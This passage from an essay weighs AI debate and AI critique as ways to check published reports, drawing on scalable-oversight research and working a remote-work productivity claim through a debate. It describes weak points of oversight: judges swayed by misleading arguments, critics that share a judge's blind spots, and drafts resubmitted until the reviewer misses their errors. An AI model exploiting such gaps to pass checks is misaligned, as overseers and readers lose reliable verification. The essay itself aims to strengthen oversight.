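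*Empirical Progress on Debate* describes *sandwiching*, a test that publishers could borrow. A non-expert supervises an AI system using some method, and researchers check whether the results reach an expert's standard. A publisher could give a junior analyst a report and an AI critique of it, give a specialist the same report, and compare their corrections.

Results about training and proofs carry over much less, because they depend on incentives and rules that commercial checks lack. Experiments with human judges fall in between. Carro and colleagues found evidence that debate helps human oversight, but little evidence that it helps weaker AI judges. This favours tools that show the dispute to a reader over tools that let another model settle it.

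Oversight researchers can in turn learn from commercial experience that critics need access to data and code, and that readers ignore noisy reviews. Evidence of shared errors is also relevant to them. Every judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiment came from the same company as its critic, so the two may have had the same blind spots. A higher score on a benchmark like DRACO is less relevant, because better presentation and fuller coverage don't show that a judge can resist a misleading argument.

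### One claim under two kinds of check

Suppose a think tank reports that remote work raised output per worker by 8%. The figure comes from an AI agent, which calculated from company records that output per worker rose 8% more at firms that adopted remote work than at firms that didn't.

In draft and review, the second model confirms that 8% matches the table. Because the firms chose whether to adopt remote work, something else may explain the difference, so the model changes "raised output per worker by 8%" to "was associated with 8% higher output per worker". The editor then has to decide whether to publish the more careful sentence, possibly without knowing why the wording changed. Neither model has checked how the firms counted their workers.

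In a judged debate, Alice defends the original claim, Bob attacks it and the editor judges. Alice has to split the claim into parts that would establish it together:

1. Output per worker rose 8% more at the remote firms than at the others.
2. The worker count covers everyone who did the firms' work, both before and after the change.
3. Without remote work, both groups would have grown at the same rate.

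Bob disputes the worker count. He quotes a line from the notes that came with the data, which says the count covers employees on the payroll and leaves out contractors. He adds that several remote firms moved employees onto contracts. The editor now only has to check whether the count includes contractors. The editor opens the notes, sees that it doesn't, and rules against Alice.

The omission could explain the whole result. Imagine a firm where 1,080 employees produce $108 million of output a year, or $100,000 each. The firm moves 80 of them onto contracts, and everyone keeps doing the same work. Output per employee becomes

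$$\frac{\$108{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000} = \$108{,}000$$

which is 8% higher, although nobody produces any more. The reviewer's softer wording would still have misled readers, because the fault was in the number as well as in the causal claim.

After the debate, the editor still doesn't know the true effect and has to decide whether to ask for a new calculation that includes contractors or drop the claim. If the notes had shown that the count did include contractors, Bob would have lost, even though nobody had checked the other two parts. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Bob would draw one of the three parts at random instead of choosing one based on what he had read. A single debate would then have a one in three chance of reaching the false part, and eight debates would have a 96% chance of reaching it at least once.

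The assumption about equal growth would be harder to settle, because no document records how the remote firms would have grown without remote work. Alice and Bob could narrow the dispute to whether the two groups grew at similar rates over the previous five years, which the editor could check in a table. The editor would still have to judge whether past growth rates are good enough evidence.

The editor's decision corrects only this report, but in oversight training the verdict would also lower Alice's reward. After many similar losses, Alice might learn to check how a dataset counts workers before writing about productivity.

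A publisher could get much of the benefit without a full debate by asking the reviewer for its most serious objection, with a quotation and a question that the editor can check.

### What "checked by AI debate" should disclose

Engelland reports three safeguards that Zafar Khan wants for AI advisors: openness about the data they use, sources that people can verify, and a human who is accountable for each decision. Publishers should adopt these, but they leave out how well the check works. A useful statement for the remote-work report might read:

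> Claude reviewed GPT's draft on 3 December 2026, with instructions to find its most serious faults. This was the first draft we submitted for review. Claude could open the cited papers but not the company data. It objected to 14 of the report's 120 claims. We changed nine, and an appendix explains why we kept the other five. In a test on claims from older reports, Claude objected to 30 of 50 false claims and 5 of 50 true ones. An economist made the final decisions.

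Readers can use the test results to estimate how many errors remain among the claims that Claude didn't flag. The sentence about company data shows that Claude could not have checked the worker count there. The number of drafts matters because a report that passed on its twentieth attempt may have passed only because the reviewer misses the kinds of errors it still contains.

DeepMind warned the judge in its prompt that the critic had to look for flaws even in a correct solution. Readers need the same warning to know how much weight to give an objection. Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, and readers can more easily make that mistake when a publisher reports only that a document passed.

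The example statement calls the process a review because no model defended the draft and no separate judge heard both sides. A publisher that uses the word "debate" should say who argued each side, who gave the verdict and which claims they debated.
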